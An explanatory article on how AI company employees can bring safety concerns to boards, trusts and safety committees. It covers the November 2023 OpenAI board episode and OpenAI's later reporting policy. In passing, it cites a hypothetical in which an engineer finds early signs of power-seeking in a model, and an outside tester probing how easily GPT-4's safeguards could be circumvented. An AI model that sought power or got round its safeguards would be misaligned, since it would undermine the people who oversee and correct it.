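# Staff reporting routes to boards, trusts and independent safety committees at AI companies

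## How news of a safety problem reaches a board

A company's board of directors oversees its executives but gets most of its information from them. At a company that builds advanced AI, a researcher may know that a safety test was too weak, while the directors who could delay the release know only what the chief executive's presentation covered. Staff reporting routes let employees take such a concern to directors, to a committee of directors or to an outside trust, sometimes without going through management. Several AI developers have put such routes in writing since 2024, and laws in California and the European Union now govern parts of them. The idea is older, since listed US companies have long run hotlines to the directors who oversee their accounts.

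### Boards, committees and trusts

In an ordinary corporation, the stockholders elect the directors, the directors choose and oversee the chief executive, and the chief executive's team hires and manages everyone else. *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, Anthropic's 2023 explanation of its own structure, describes this default and then how Anthropic departs from it. Directors do not run the company day to day. The corporate governance principles of the OECD, an organisation of 38 mostly wealthy countries, were revised in 2023 and list a board's tasks, including guiding strategy, reviewing how the company manages risk and, when necessary, replacing senior executives.

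Some directors also hold management jobs, and the chief executive often has a seat. An independent director is not an employee or executive and has no tie to the company that could compromise their judgment. According to the OECD, the usual tests of independence cover family and business links to management and any pay from the company beyond a director's fee. Many countries also limit how long a director can serve and still count as independent.

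Directors who are independent of a company tend to know less about it. The economists Adams and Ferreira open a working paper on boards with a remark from *The Economist* that independent directors "depend largely on the chief executive and the company's management for information". One remedy is to seat more managers on the board, so that outside directors hear from somebody besides the chief executive. Boumosleh and Reeb (2009), in *Inside directors, managerial competition*, found that a larger share of insiders was correlated with lower pay and less influence for the chief executive, though the correlation weakened as the number of insiders grew. These insiders are senior managers, so the finding offers little to a researcher three levels below them.

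A board committee is a small group of directors who handle one subject for the full board. The audit committee, which at listed US companies consists of independent directors, oversees the accounts and often receives complaints. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee (SSC), part of the board of the nonprofit that controls the company, can halt a model's release. The OECD holds that committees support the board, but the full board remains responsible for decisions unless the law provides otherwise.

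Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) stands outside the board, and its trustees have no financial stake in the company. They hold Class T shares, which carry the power to elect directors, according to *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). By November 2026 the trust could appoint and remove four of Anthropic's seven directors, as Stokel-Walker reported in *As Anthropic Goes Public* (2026). Anthropic explains that the existing trustees choose new ones in consultation with the company, and that the trust also advises the board and the leadership. But the company expected the board to keep making the important decisions. An employee who takes a safety problem to a trustee therefore reaches someone who can advise the directors and eventually replace most of them. This power works more slowly than that of a member of OpenAI's committee,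 who has a say over the release in question.

### How a warning loses force on the way up

Suppose a researcher at an AI company concludes, ten days before a launch, that the company's tests were too shallow to rule out that the new model could help someone build a biological weapon. The researcher tells a manager. The manager raises it with the executive in charge of research, who mentions it to the chief executive, whose staff write the paper that directors read before their next meeting. Each person along the way decides what to pass on, and most have a reason to pass on slightly less than they heard.

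Some information about a safety problem is lost before anyone reports it. Schuett (2023), in *Frontier AI developers need an internal audit function*, points out that the people who evaluate a model during its development are often the people building it. They want to release it and may unintentionally play down a worrying result. An employee who does see the problem may stay silent out of loyalty or fear. Schuett imagines an engineer who becomes convinced that a model shows early signs of seeking power, and a research lead who wants to release it anyway and threatens to fire the engineer for speaking up. More senior staff give more weight to the cost of delay. Several developers have promised to pause if their safeguards fall short of a model's capabilities, and Schuett argues that because a pause is expensive, everyone involved has a strong incentive to find the safeguards adequate. Finally,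 executives might tell part-time directors what they think the board wants to hear.

The loss of the space shuttle Columbia is a well-documented case of warnings weakening as they move up an organisation. In January 2003 a piece of insulating foam struck the shuttle during launch, and it broke up on its return, killing seven astronauts. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's report that August traced what had happened to engineers' concerns during the flight. The team assessing the damage had relied on a computer model calibrated on debris of 3 cubic inches, while the foam was an estimated 1,920 cubic inches, 640 times larger. The team put that comparison at the bottom of a slide whose title referred to the test data's "conservatism". Its briefing, already cut to fit the schedule, took 40 minutes, but was reduced to a three-minute item for the Mission Management Team, the managers in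 charge of the flight. Engineers at two NASA centres e-mailed colleagues about how worried they were, but those e-mails never reached the Mission Management Team. Managers also refused the engineers' request for pictures of the shuttle in orbit, which left the engineers having to prove the danger without what could have been their best evidence.

None of this required anyone to lie. The investigators observed that people shorten information as they pass it up a hierarchy, that weak signals get lost, and that people stop treating a problem as a problem when a reassuring conclusion is repeated often enough. A corporate board is further removed from the engineers than the Mission Management Team was.

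Engineers whose warnings proved right look more convincing in hindsight than they did at the time, and a board that received every worried e-mail would be no better informed. Schuett mentions "assurance fatigue", which sets in when the same directors receive too many uncoordinated reports. Somebody has to choose which concerns reach the board, and what matters is whether that person has a stake in the outcome.

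### When the concern is about the chief executive

A researcher whose manager drops a safety concern can usually take it to the manager's manager. This doesn't work if the concern is that the chief executive overrode the safety team, or told directors about a review that never took place. Everyone in the researcher's management chain works for the chief executive, and at most companies the head of human resources and the lawyers do too. The chief executive also has a lot of influence over what the board reads, and directors have trouble noticing an omission because it looks the same to them as an absence of news. OpenAI's directors gave a version of this problem as their reason for dismissing Sam Altman in November 2023, when they said he had not been "consistently candid" with them.

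Sending the report to a specialist department does not necessarily help. Transformer's December 2025 article *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* objected that OpenAI's reporting channels ran through its legal team, which would also have to respond on the company's behalf.

Other industries rely on internal audit for this, which Schuett describes as a team inside the company that is organisationally independent of senior management and reports to the board, usually to its audit committee. The head of internal audit tells directors how far to trust the chief risk officer's account of how large the risks are. Schuett found no public evidence that the leading AI developers had such a team, and proposed that they set one up, partly as a contact point for whistleblowers. *How to design an AI ethics board* (2023) would give the whistleblower role to an ethics board, which could take a case to the directors,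 provided that employees know about it and trust it. A determined chief executive could defeat either design, and Schuett concedes that senior management can capture internal audit too.

### Concerns that break no law

Companies set up misconduct hotlines for problems such as fraud, harassment and bribery, where an investigator can find out whether somebody broke a rule. Many AI safety concerns are different. A weak evaluation, or a launch date that leaves too little time for testing, may not break any law.

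OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) treats reports of misconduct and safety concerns differently. A credible allegation of misconduct goes to an investigation team, which gathers documents, interviews people and tries to determine whether a violation occurred. Gaps in launch processes and insufficient safeguards are classed as "AI Safety Concerns". When an employee escalates one of these, the Compliance team reviews it with experts and may either conclude that the right people are already dealing with it or send it higher. OpenAI states that this review is not a formal investigation, but it forbids retaliation over either kind of report.

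There is a fair argument for the distinction. Judging whether an evaluation was good enough takes a lot of context, and informed people disagree about it in good faith, so an investigator cannot settle the question as they could settle whether an expense claim was false. Still, the employee ends up without a finding, and possibly with less legal protection. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) notes that existing whistleblower protections tend to apply only if the person reports on an appropriate topic and follows the established procedure. Iskander Haykel, a policy analyst at the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, told Transformer that rules built around violations of existing law might not easily cover warnings of catastrophe. Haykel thought even a rule about public health could miss something like the risks of AI persuasion.

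### Direct routes and management summaries

A direct route lets an employee put information before a director, trustee or board committee without it first passing through a manager or executive. The closest thing to an international benchmark is the OECD's recommendation that boards give workers "confidential direct access to someone independent on the board", often a member of the audit or ethics committee. The recommendation is not binding, and it covers illegal or unethical practices, which may not include a rushed safety evaluation.

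A management summary differs from an employee's own report, even when both arrive in the same board papers. A quarterly table from compliance staff might show that employees filed eleven complaints and that nine are now closed. Directors can spot trends in such tables, and a sudden rise in complaints should prompt questions. But the table leaves out what the employees wrote, and whoever compiled it chose how to describe each complaint.

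Escalation by a gatekeeper falls between reporting directly to the board and reporting to management. OpenAI's Compliance team can pass a safety concern to the board's Safety and Security Committee "as appropriate", so the concern may well reach directors, but the employee cannot make that happen. A hotline run by an outside firm is a direct route if the firm forwards reports to the independent director who chairs the audit committee, but not if it forwards them to the company's top lawyer, because management then sees them first.

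Reports can also be anonymous, meaning nobody at the company knows who wrote them, or confidential, meaning the recipient knows but must not tell anyone. Anonymous reporting requires less trust, but if only four people ran a test, the content of a report about it may reveal who wrote it. Anonymity also makes follow-up harder, and OpenAI warns that it might be unable to investigate a misconduct report that is too vague. Its reporting line helps by letting staff ask an anonymous reporter further questions without learning who it is. A confidential report allows an ordinary conversation, which suits a technical dispute better, but the reporter has to rely on one person's discretion.

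### Six questions to ask of any route

Two companies can both promise that staff may reach the board and mean very different things by it. Six questions bring out the differences.

1. Who is the first recipient? This is the person or team who opens the report and decides where it goes next. A compliance officer and an independent director may be equally careful readers, but the chief executive can overrule only one of them.

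2. Which subjects does the route cover? It may be open only to reports of lawbreaking, or also to breaches of the company's own safety policy, or to any good-faith worry that a model could do harm.

3. What happens if an executive is the one accused? There should be a rule that takes that person out of the handling, and another address for the report. OpenAI, for instance, undertakes to check for conflicts of interest before it assigns a misconduct report to a team.

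4. How does the company protect the reporter? Retaliation means any harm to a person's job or standing inflicted because that person raised a concern, and it can be as quiet as leaving someone out of meetings. Coverage matters too. Extending protection to contractors may require extra channels and legal work, according to *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, and contractors may be the ones who saw the problem.

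5. What can the final recipient do? Some can stop a release or replace directors. Others can only ask questions of the executives, and then have to judge the answers without experts of their own.

6. What shows that people use the route? Karl Koch, founder of the AI Whistleblowing Initiative, which campaigns for such channels, wants companies to publish how many reports they receive and how each was resolved. OpenAI had not committed to that by December 2025, Transformer reported. Even published figures need care, because a year with no reports could mean that nothing went wrong or that nobody trusted the channel.

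## How staff concerns reached OpenAI's directors before the November 2023 firing

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned to the job five days later, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving the board. OpenAI set up its hotline and its Safety and Security Committee only after this, so anyone who wanted to raise concerns with the directors in 2022 or 2023 had to find their own way to do it. The most important of the few who did were Mira Murati, the chief technology officer, and Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist.

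By then the board had six members. Altman, Sutskever and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, worked at the company. The independent directors were Adam D'Angelo, who ran the question-and-answer site Quora; Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher; and Tasha McCauley, a technology entrepreneur. Sutskever was therefore both an informant and a voting director.

Much of the evidence comes from a lawsuit in which Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, accused Altman and Brockman of abandoning the organisation's charitable mission. Sutskever's sworn answers to lawyers on 1 October 2025 appear in *Ilya Sutskever Deposition Transcript*, and jurors in Oakland watched recorded testimony from Murati, Toner and McCauley in May 2026. On 18 May the judge accepted an advisory jury's finding that Musk had sued too late and dismissed the claims, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*, so the verdict did not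 settle which witnesses were right about the firing. Outside the courtroom, the best sources are an interview that Toner gave in 2024 and the reporting of Keach Hagey of *The Wall Street Journal*, who relied on insiders' accounts.

### What the directors found out late

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 without telling the board first. Toner said on The TED AI Show in May 2024 that the directors had learned about it on Twitter. In the same interview, she said Altman had for years withheld information from the board, misrepresented events and sometimes lied outright (Fortune, 2024). She repeated the ChatGPT account under oath. *All of the updates from Elon Musk and Sam Altman's battle* (Robertson, Lopatto and Field, 2026) reports her testimony that she had seen screenshots on Twitter and wasn't surprised, because she was "used to the board not being very informed about things". Shivon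 Zilis, another director at the time, testified that the whole board had complained. Zilis is far from a neutral witness because she has four children with Musk, as RTÉ noted in its trial report, but McCauley gave much the same account, according to Shopifreaks' *Former OpenAI employees testify at Musk trial that company prioritized product launches* (2026).

Bret Taylor and Larry Summers, who joined OpenAI's board after the firing, answered in *The Economist* that ChatGPT's launch had not looked important. They wrote that it had started as a research project built on GPT-3.5, a model that had already been available for more than eight months. *The Atlantic* reported that some employees had bet on how many people would use ChatGPT in the first week, and the highest guess was 100,000. A launch that staff expected to be small might well not reach a board's agenda. Toner objected to a habit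 of such omissions more than to this one, and her other examples are harder to excuse.

Toner said in the interview that Altman had never told the board he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund, although he described himself as an independent director with no financial interest in the company. *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, DeepLearning.AI's summary of Hagey's reporting, describes the directors' surprise at learning that he personally owned the $175 million fund. Hagey traced the discovery to a dinner party in the summer of 2023, where a director overheard someone talking about it. OpenAI said that putting the fund in Altman's name had been the quickest way to start it, that the arrangement was temporary and that he had no personal investment in it. He gave up ownership in April 2024. Even if OpenAI's explanation is right and Altman gained nothing, the directors had been counting him as independent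 without knowing a fact they needed to judge whether he was.

The third example involves the staff. OpenAI and Microsoft ran a joint Deployment Safety Board, a panel separate from the board of directors that reviewed models before release. By Hagey's account, Microsoft tested GPT-4 in India without the panel's approval, and Altman didn't tell the directors. Shopifreaks reported that Rosie Campbell, who worked on OpenAI's AGI readiness team, testified about the same incident. In *OpenAI #16*, Zvi Mowshowitz found further confirmation in an investigation that *The New Yorker* published in April 2026. In her 2024 interview, Toner complained more generally that Altman had several times given the board inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes.

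Hagey reported that the directors learned about the India breach from an employee, who stopped one of them in a hallway after a long board meeting in which neither Altman nor Brockman had mentioned it. This direct route worked, but it depended on a director running into an employee who knew about the breach and was willing to mention it. That can't have happened often, since Sutskever testified that he saw McCauley at OpenAI's premises about as often as the board met. He believed that Toner lived in Washington at least part of the time, and he didn't think she had come to every meeting in person.

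Directors could also find problems by checking for themselves. In the winter of 2022, according to *The Fall and Rise of Sam Altman*, Altman told the board that the joint safety panel had approved three "somewhat controversial" enhancements to GPT-4, and Toner later learned that it had approved only one. But directors had to know what to check. Nathan Labenz, an outside tester for OpenAI who tried to make an early version of GPT-4 misbehave, later said that the board had not tried the model before its early release and did not know how easily users could get around its safeguards.

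At least one researcher, Jan Leike, who worked on keeping advanced AI under human control, wrote to the board that OpenAI was "prioritizing the product and revenue above all else", according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, a summary of the *New Yorker* investigation. But when Toner testified about whose concerns had moved the directors forward, she named Murati and Sutskever. They had screenshots, whereas Leike had offered a judgment about priorities, on which a chief executive is entitled to disagree.

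### Murati's complaints to Altman

Murati had first raised her concerns with her boss, Sam Altman. Field (2026), in *Mira Murati's deposition pulled back the curtain on Sam Altman's ouster*, describes a list of complaints dated 30 September 2022 that Murati apparently shared with Altman directly. She wrote that constant panic about projects and people was producing "chaos and churn", that priorities kept changing, and that the company's most cited goal was $100 million in revenue. She also asked Altman to bring his worries about her work to her rather than let her hear them from other people. The list seems to have been a frustrated executive's attempt to fix a working relationship, and Murati stood by it in her testimony.

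Hagey reported that Brockman, who reported to Murati, went over her head to Altman whenever he and Murati disagreed, and that Murati objected. According to Hagey, Altman responded by bringing the head of human resources to his one-to-one meetings with Murati until she said she would not share her feedback with the board. Sutskever later gave the episode its own section in his memo, under a heading about "subtle retaliation". He named Diane Yoon from human resources as having sat in on the meetings, but testified that he never asked her about them.

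If Hagey's account is accurate, Altman knew that Murati might go to the directors and used an ordinary management meeting to discourage her. A policy against retaliation would be hard to apply here, because Murati kept her job and title, and a chief executive could justify having human resources at the meeting on other grounds.

One of Murati's complaints concerned safety. She testified that Altman had told her OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model, GPT-4 Turbo, to skip the joint safety panel, and that this was false (Peters, *Mira Murati tells the court that she couldn't trust Sam Altman's words*, 2026). Asked whether she believed Altman had been telling the truth, she answered "no" (Futurism, *Under Oath*). Hagey reported that Jason Kwon, the company's top lawyer, denied saying the model could skip the panel. *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos'* (Khaleej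 Times, 2026) quotes Murati's broader worry that Altman would tell one person one thing and another person the opposite.

Yet Murati also testified that her concerns were "completely management related". That description is odd given the story about the lawyers, but it's probably sincere. An employee, especially one who has spent a year dealing with a boss who says whatever is convenient, can see a false statement about a safety review as more of the same behavior. Someone who sees the problem that way would be unlikely to report it through a channel labelled "safety".

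### From screenshots to a 52-page memo

Sutskever had been thinking about replacing Altman for at least a year. He testified that he didn't act because it wasn't feasible, and that he was waiting until the majority of the board was "not obviously friendly with Sam". That happened after several directors left in quick succession. Sutskever had co-founded the company and could speak to every other director whenever he liked, but he held back for months because he expected too many of them to side with Altman.

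RTÉ reported that Sutskever spent about a year gathering evidence for the directors, while Bloomberg Government's *Altman Testifies About 'Hair-Raising' OpenAI Chat With Musk* reported that he spent about a year thinking about his concerns. Sutskever's deposition fits the second account better. In it, he objected even to the word "planning" and said he collected the screenshots only after the independent directors asked for them.

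Toner and Sutskever agree on how the conversation with the directors began. Toner testified that Sutskever contacted her with serious concerns about Altman, as Robertson and colleagues reported. The two had not been in frequent contact before that. Sutskever said he talked with the independent directors, and then one of them, most likely D'Angelo, or perhaps all three together, asked whether he had screenshots.

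Accounts differ on whether Murati took her concerns to the board or directors came to her. Mike Isaac (2024) of *The New York Times* reported in March that she had approached the board with concerns about Altman's leadership in the weeks before the firing. Murati responded in a note to staff, which Isaac also posted, that she had never reached out to the board about Altman but had given feedback when individual directors contacted her. In Hagey's account, Murati brought her complaints to the board. Nobody disputes that she and the directors talked, and Toner testified that those conversations were a significant factor in the decision. But if Murati's version is right, the directors got some of their best information by asking for it, and they would not have received it through a hotline that relied on staff to call.

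Most, and possibly all, of the screenshots in Sutskever's memo to the board came from Murati. He testified that he used them to build a picture from many small pieces of evidence. The 52-page memo began by claiming that Altman showed a "consistent pattern of lying" and set his executives against one another. Sutskever also wrote a second memo, which criticized Brockman, and sent it to the board.

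Sutskever sent the memo on Altman only to D'Angelo, Toner and McCauley, because sending it to the other two directors, Altman and Brockman, would have warned them. When Musk's lawyer asked why he hadn't sent it to Altman, Sutskever replied that if Altman had learned of the discussions, "he would just find a way to make them disappear". He used a form of disappearing email because he worried that the memos would leak, though he called this a "generalized concern" and couldn't name a particular consequence. He testified that he wanted the directors to know about his concerns, but he already believed that they should dismiss Altman.

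Sutskever could choose his recipients because he knew all the directors personally and knew which of them were independent. A researcher would have had to guess. An email to a shared board address would have alerted Altman and Brockman, who were both directors.

### How much the directors could check

During the deposition, OpenAI's lawyer Sarah Eddy went through the memo claim by claim and asked Sutskever how he knew each one. He usually answered that Murati had told him. For example, he had written that Altman's previous employer, the start-up investor Y Combinator, had pushed Altman out for similar behaviour. Brad Lightcap, another OpenAI executive, had told Murati this, and she told Sutskever, who told the directors. Sutskever never spoke to Lightcap about it. He had also written that the payments company Stripe had "essentially fired" Brockman. Murati had told him this too, and he hadn't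 thought to ask Brockman.

The claim about GPT-4 Turbo matters most for safety, but it was no better supported. Sutskever had not talked to Kwon, the lawyer whose supposed advice was at issue. By the time of the deposition, he could not say whether the model had gone through the joint safety panel or whether Altman had wanted it to. He told Eddy that he had thought he knew, but that his knowledge was second-hand. In November 2023 the directors had Murati's word, her screenshots and Sutskever's confidence in her. Her later testimony supports the claim about what Altman told her.

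Some of the memo was first-hand. Sutskever testified that Altman had told him and Jakub Pachocki, a fellow researcher, conflicting things about how the company would be run. The directors weren't relying on the memo alone, because they had their own experience of the GPT-4 approvals and the startup fund. When asked whether he had since learned facts that changed his view, Sutskever said no, and added that he had learned "the critical importance of firsthand knowledge for matters like this". He still held a financial stake in OpenAI when he testified and thought the company was probably paying his lawyers, which might have given him a reason to soften his account, but he mostly didn't.

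In the memo, Sutskever had suggested people the directors might want to talk to, including Bob McGrew and Nick Ryder. He didn't know whether anyone had followed up on this, and he could not recall discussing it with the other directors. He called the process "rushed" and attributed that to the board's inexperience in board matters.

Inexperience was one obstacle to testing the information that reached the board, and secrecy was another. Secrecy had allowed the information to get there, since the directors' informants believed Altman would shut the discussions down if he heard about them. Every additional interview would have raised that risk, and three part-time directors who suddenly started calling senior staff would quickly have aroused suspicion. A permanent investigator, such as an internal audit team of the kind Schuett proposed, would have eased this problem because it interviews people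 as part of its normal work. Questions to Kwon about what advice he had given on a model would not have stood out.

### The firing and the staff letter

On 16 November Toner, McCauley, D'Angelo and Sutskever signed a document that ended Altman's employment and made Murati interim chief executive. The short public explanation the next day concerned Altman's candour and gave no examples. Altman testified that the directors told him only that he had not been consistently candid and that they weren't going to get into why, Lopatto (2026) reported. In his testimony he also attributed the dispute to "misunderstandings" and denied trying to deceive the board, according to ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates*.

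Hagey reported that the directors kept quiet largely to protect Murati. Their most damaging examples had come from her in confidence, and anyone who saw the screenshots could have worked out whose they were, so the directors could not explain the firing without exposing her. McCauley testified that the directors meanwhile heard reports of Altman and Brockman calling employees to tell them there had been "an evil coup" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026).

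Murati could have resolved this by speaking for herself. Toner testified that Murati didn't, and that she seemed "totally uninterested" in telling her team how much her conversations with the directors had contributed to the firing. According to Field, Murati had told the board she did not want to serve as interim chief executive unless it could "legitimize" the decision. Toner thought Murati had failed to see that her own support would have legitimized it. Robertson and colleagues reported that Murati explained in her testimony that the company was at "catastrophic risk of falling apart" and that the board's process had been neither trustworthy nor transparent. She said much the same at a Bloomberg conference in June 2026, according to the Chinese news site ifeng Tech (2026), adding that OpenAI would probably have fallen apart if she hadn't acted quickly.

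The accounts conflict over what Murati knew. According to Hagey, the directors asked her to take over without telling her why they had fired Altman. But in the early hours of Monday 20 November, Murati texted Altman that the directors had "walked me through all the reasons". Both could be true if the directors gave her their reasons only over the weekend, when she was already helping Altman to return. Either way, the board seems to have made its plan depend on Murati without first agreeing with her what she would say in public.

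Within days at least nine in ten employees had signed a letter demanding that the board reverse its decision and threatening to leave for a new Microsoft subsidiary under Altman and Brockman. Field puts the number of signatures at more than 750, and ifeng Tech at over 700 out of about 770 employees. Murati's name came first. Sutskever, who had voted for the dismissal, signed three days after it was announced. The signatories complained about the process the board had used to remove Altman and about its decision to replace Murati as interim chief executive two days later.

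Hardly any of the staff had seen the memo, so their letter doesn't show what they thought of the concerns. They also had money at stake. Hagey, speaking on the podcast network TWiT, said employees were looking at "millions of dollars each" from a pending share sale that valued the company at $90 billion, and expected their shares to be worthless without Altman. Microsoft had offered all of them jobs, which made their threat to leave believable. The directors also made a poor case in person. Sutskever recalled a meeting at which executives warned that OpenAI would be destroyed unless Altman returned, and that its destruction would be inconsistent with its mission. Toner replied, in substance, that destroying the company could be consistent with the mission. She may have been right about the nonprofit's charter, but people whose jobs were at risk were unlikely to find this persuasive.

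Hagey had written that Sutskever expected employees to cheer Altman's firing. Sutskever corrected this under oath, saying he had not expected them to feel strongly either way. He had worked with them for years and still misjudged them badly, which suggests that the board's information was narrow. The directors had learned a great deal about Altman from a few senior people, but almost nothing about what other employees thought of him.

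The November 2023 firing is weak evidence that staff could reach OpenAI's board. The people who brought the board a case it would act on were the chief technology officer and a co-founder with a board seat, and even they hid what they were doing. The episode is better evidence of what recipients need once they get a report. The directors used the strongest formal power a board has, which is to fire the chief executive, but they had no way to confirm what they had heard and no account of it that they could give to 770 people without naming the source.

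### What the law firm found

The departing directors made an independent investigation a condition of leaving, according to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*. OpenAI's new board gave the investigation to the law firm WilmerHale, under a committee of Taylor and Summers. They later wrote that the firm had conducted dozens of interviews, including with Toner and McCauley, and reviewed more than 30,000 documents.

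OpenAI published a summary of WilmerHale's findings in March 2024. The firm attributed the firing to a loss of trust between the board and Altman. It concluded that the directors had not realised that removing him would "destabilize" the company, and that they had acted without letting him address their concerns (Gerut, 2024, *Sam Altman confirms return to OpenAI board*). It found that the decision "did not arise out of concerns regarding product safety or security", or out of worries about the pace of development or the company's finances. It also found that the board had the discretion to dismiss Altman, but that his conduct had not required it.

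WilmerHale and the former directors agree that trust had broken down, so their accounts are closer than the public argument suggests. Toner never claimed that the board fired Altman over a dangerous model. She said in 2024 that all four directors had concluded that they couldn't believe what he told them. McCauley testified to "real doubts that we could trust what the CEO was telling us". WilmerHale and the directors differ over whether the breakdown was reason enough to dismiss him, and over how much it had to do with safety.

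The former directors have the stronger argument on safety, up to a point. The information they said they could not trust included which GPT-4 features the joint panel had approved and whether Microsoft had waited for approval in India. A board that depends on its chief executive to tell it whether safety reviews took place can't separate his candour from safety. David Schizer, a former dean of Columbia Law School, told the jury that a nonprofit board could not accept a chief executive releasing a model without a safety review and misleading people about whether it needed one, even if the model turned out to be safe. But Musk's lawyers were paying Schizer $1,500 an hour, and he was assuming their version of the facts, which included the GPT-4 Turbo story that Sutskever could not vouch for. WilmerHale's finding was also about why the directors fired Altman, and they could have had good reason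 to worry about safety reviews and still have fired him mainly because he misled them about many things.

Taylor and Summers also wrote that they had found Altman "highly forthcoming" during six months of almost daily contact with the company. Their first-hand account deserves some weight, because they had ample opportunity to notice evasion. But it is weak evidence about his conduct in 2022 and 2023, since a chief executive who has just lost his job over his candour and then regained it has good reason to be careful with the next board.

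The review has critics. Zilis testified that she was concerned the firm had not told the public what really happened. According to *Sam Altman and the Question of Trust at OpenAI*, six people close to the inquiry alleged that its design limited transparency, and investigators at first failed to contact some key figures. They did interview Sutskever, who saw no reason to doubt Taylor's and Summers's independence but felt too far removed to judge the investigation. According to the same summary, WilmerHale briefed Taylor and Summers orally and produced no written report. Murati and Sutskever had taken considerable risks to give the board their evidence, and without a report neither they nor anyone else at OpenAI could see which of their claims the investigators had confirmed.

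## OpenAI's written reporting routes since 2024 and its Safety and Security Committee

In April 2024, OpenAI opened the Integrity Line, a 24-hour hotline that takes anonymous reports from employees who would rather not go to a manager, human resources, Compliance or Legal (OpenAI, 2026). The first public version of its *Raising Concerns Policy*, from October 2024, was three pages long, and the January 2026 revision is 13. In *OpenAI Expands Their Raising Concerns Policy* (2026), Karl Koch's campaign group, AIWI, says OpenAI was the first leading AI developer to publish such a policy and calls the current text the most comprehensive in the industry.

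An executive in Murati's position could now report a concern in writing. Whether a director read the report would depend on OpenAI's Compliance team, and partly on which of two categories the team put it in.

### From the Integrity Line to an investigator

In the earlier example, a researcher finds the biological weapon tests too shallow ten days before a launch. OpenAI would prefer the researcher to try to resolve this with colleagues first. If that fails or feels unsafe, the researcher can go to Compliance or use the Integrity Line, which Compliance also manages, so Compliance receives the report first either way. The earlier version of the policy (OpenAI, 2024) directed staff to their manager, human resources, the legal team or the hotline, and did not mention Compliance. The change partly answers Transformer's objection that the lawyers who defended the company also handled the reports.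 AIWI welcomed the change but could not tell how independent Compliance was of Legal, human resources and the executives.

Compliance then has to decide whether the issue is misconduct, which gets an investigation, or a safety concern, which gets a review. OpenAI counts "noncompliance with the Preparedness Framework", its rules for judging whether a model is safe to release, as a safety concern. It counts *intentional* violations of its AI safety policies as misconduct, along with any breach of AI safety law. So a required test that the launch team forgot gets a review, and one that the research lead knowingly skipped should get an investigation. But the researcher may know only that nobody ran the test, and an investigation is meant to find out whether somebody skipped it on purpose.

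The condition about intent is new in the 2026 revision. The October 2024 list of reportable matters already covered AI safety violations, meaning breaches of "laws, regulation, or company policies" on the safe development, testing or use of AI, whether deliberate or not. The revision therefore narrowed the misconduct category slightly, but it also opened the safety category to any good-faith worry that OpenAI's technology could harm customers, third parties or society, even if nobody has broken a rule. This is better overall for most researchers, since few of their worries would have qualified as violations.

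OpenAI aims to acknowledge a report within two business days and, barring extenuating circumstances, to give an update within 30 days. For some kinds of complaint, it may check back 30 to 45 days after closing the case to see whether the reporter has suffered retaliation. AIWI lists these timelines among the main improvements, but they appear only in the procedure for misconduct. OpenAI will tell someone who reports a safety concern when the review has ended, but it sets no deadline for doing so. If the concern were about a launch ten days away, even an update at the 30-day limit would come almost three weeks after the launch.

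A misconduct investigation at OpenAI ends with the investigator reporting to "the appropriate manager" to agree on the outcome and any discipline. This makes sense when the accused is an engineer, but a chief executive has no manager and answers only to the board. Although OpenAI checks for conflicts of interest before it assigns a case, AIWI found no separate procedure for accusations against senior leaders and no way to appeal.

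### Which reports go to the Audit Committee

In 2024 OpenAI wrote that it had a process for escalating "certain categories of concerns directly to the Audit Committee", but it did not name the categories. Financial improprieties, which came first on its list of examples, are the obvious candidate given what audit committees do. In its looser 2026 wording, OpenAI "may" notify the committee "depending on the seriousness of the allegations".

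The old wording at least implied that some reports would reach directors regardless of management's opinion. Now staff who work for management assess each report. One advantage is that a test of seriousness could catch a grave safety violation that a fixed list, probably written with accounting fraud in mind, would have missed. But employees cannot know in advance whether a report will reach a director, and neither version of the policy includes a promise to tell them afterwards.

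### Disagreement over launches and strategy

The 2024 policy had a separate category for "concerns about business or policy decisions", which included the company's strategic priorities, general direction and "research and product roadmap or launches". OpenAI's instruction was to refer these to the teams responsible for the subject. A researcher who thought a launch was premature would therefore have been sent back to the people launching the model. A complaint like Jan Leike's, that OpenAI was putting product and revenue first, would have gone to the people who had set those priorities.

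OpenAI has since dropped that instruction. It now reviews safety objections to launches, and Compliance may pass them to senior leadership, the Safety Advisory Group (an internal panel that assesses model risks and recommends safeguards) or the board's Safety and Security Committee (SSC). Reviewers may instead still apply the old category, concluding that an objection concerns a business or policy decision made with "appropriate stakeholder involvement" and taking it no further.

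This is an improvement, because someone outside the launch team now looks at the objection first. But the reviewers' stated goal is to establish whether the right people are deciding with sufficient information, so a team that consulted everyone, had all the data and still misjudged the danger would pass. OpenAI's procedures are less useful for complaints like Leike's. The company invites staff to speak up about anything that threatens "our ability to carry out our mission", but it sets out steps only for misconduct and safety concerns. An employee worried about the company's direction therefore has no procedure to follow unless they can present the worry as one about a product.

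### What protects the reporter

OpenAI's definition of retaliation now includes adverse action intended to discourage people from raising concerns, and mentions isolating someone as one of the subtler forms. This definition comes closer to covering what Hagey reported about Altman's meetings with Murati. But it exempts "honest feedback or performance management", which is probably how a chief executive would describe such meetings.

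In 2024 OpenAI prohibited its staff from trying to find out who had sent an anonymous report. The 2026 policy no longer includes this ban. Instead, OpenAI assures reporters that it cannot access the metadata that would identify them. This assurance is useful, but it does not help when the content of a report reveals who wrote it. AIWI also noticed that OpenAI's promise to ask before sharing a reporter's identity appears only in the appendix for the European Union.

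The policy also covers contractors, but OpenAI tells them to report misconduct to their own employer first unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency.

AIWI had sent OpenAI 13 recommendations on the 2024 policy, and judged that the revised version at least partly met eight of them, including three of the five it considered critical. OpenAI told AIWI that it had started revising the policy before the recommendations arrived. AIWI also listed remaining gaps, including the lack of a direct path to the Safety and Security Committee for employees who disagree with the outcome of a review.

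### A committee that once included the chief executive

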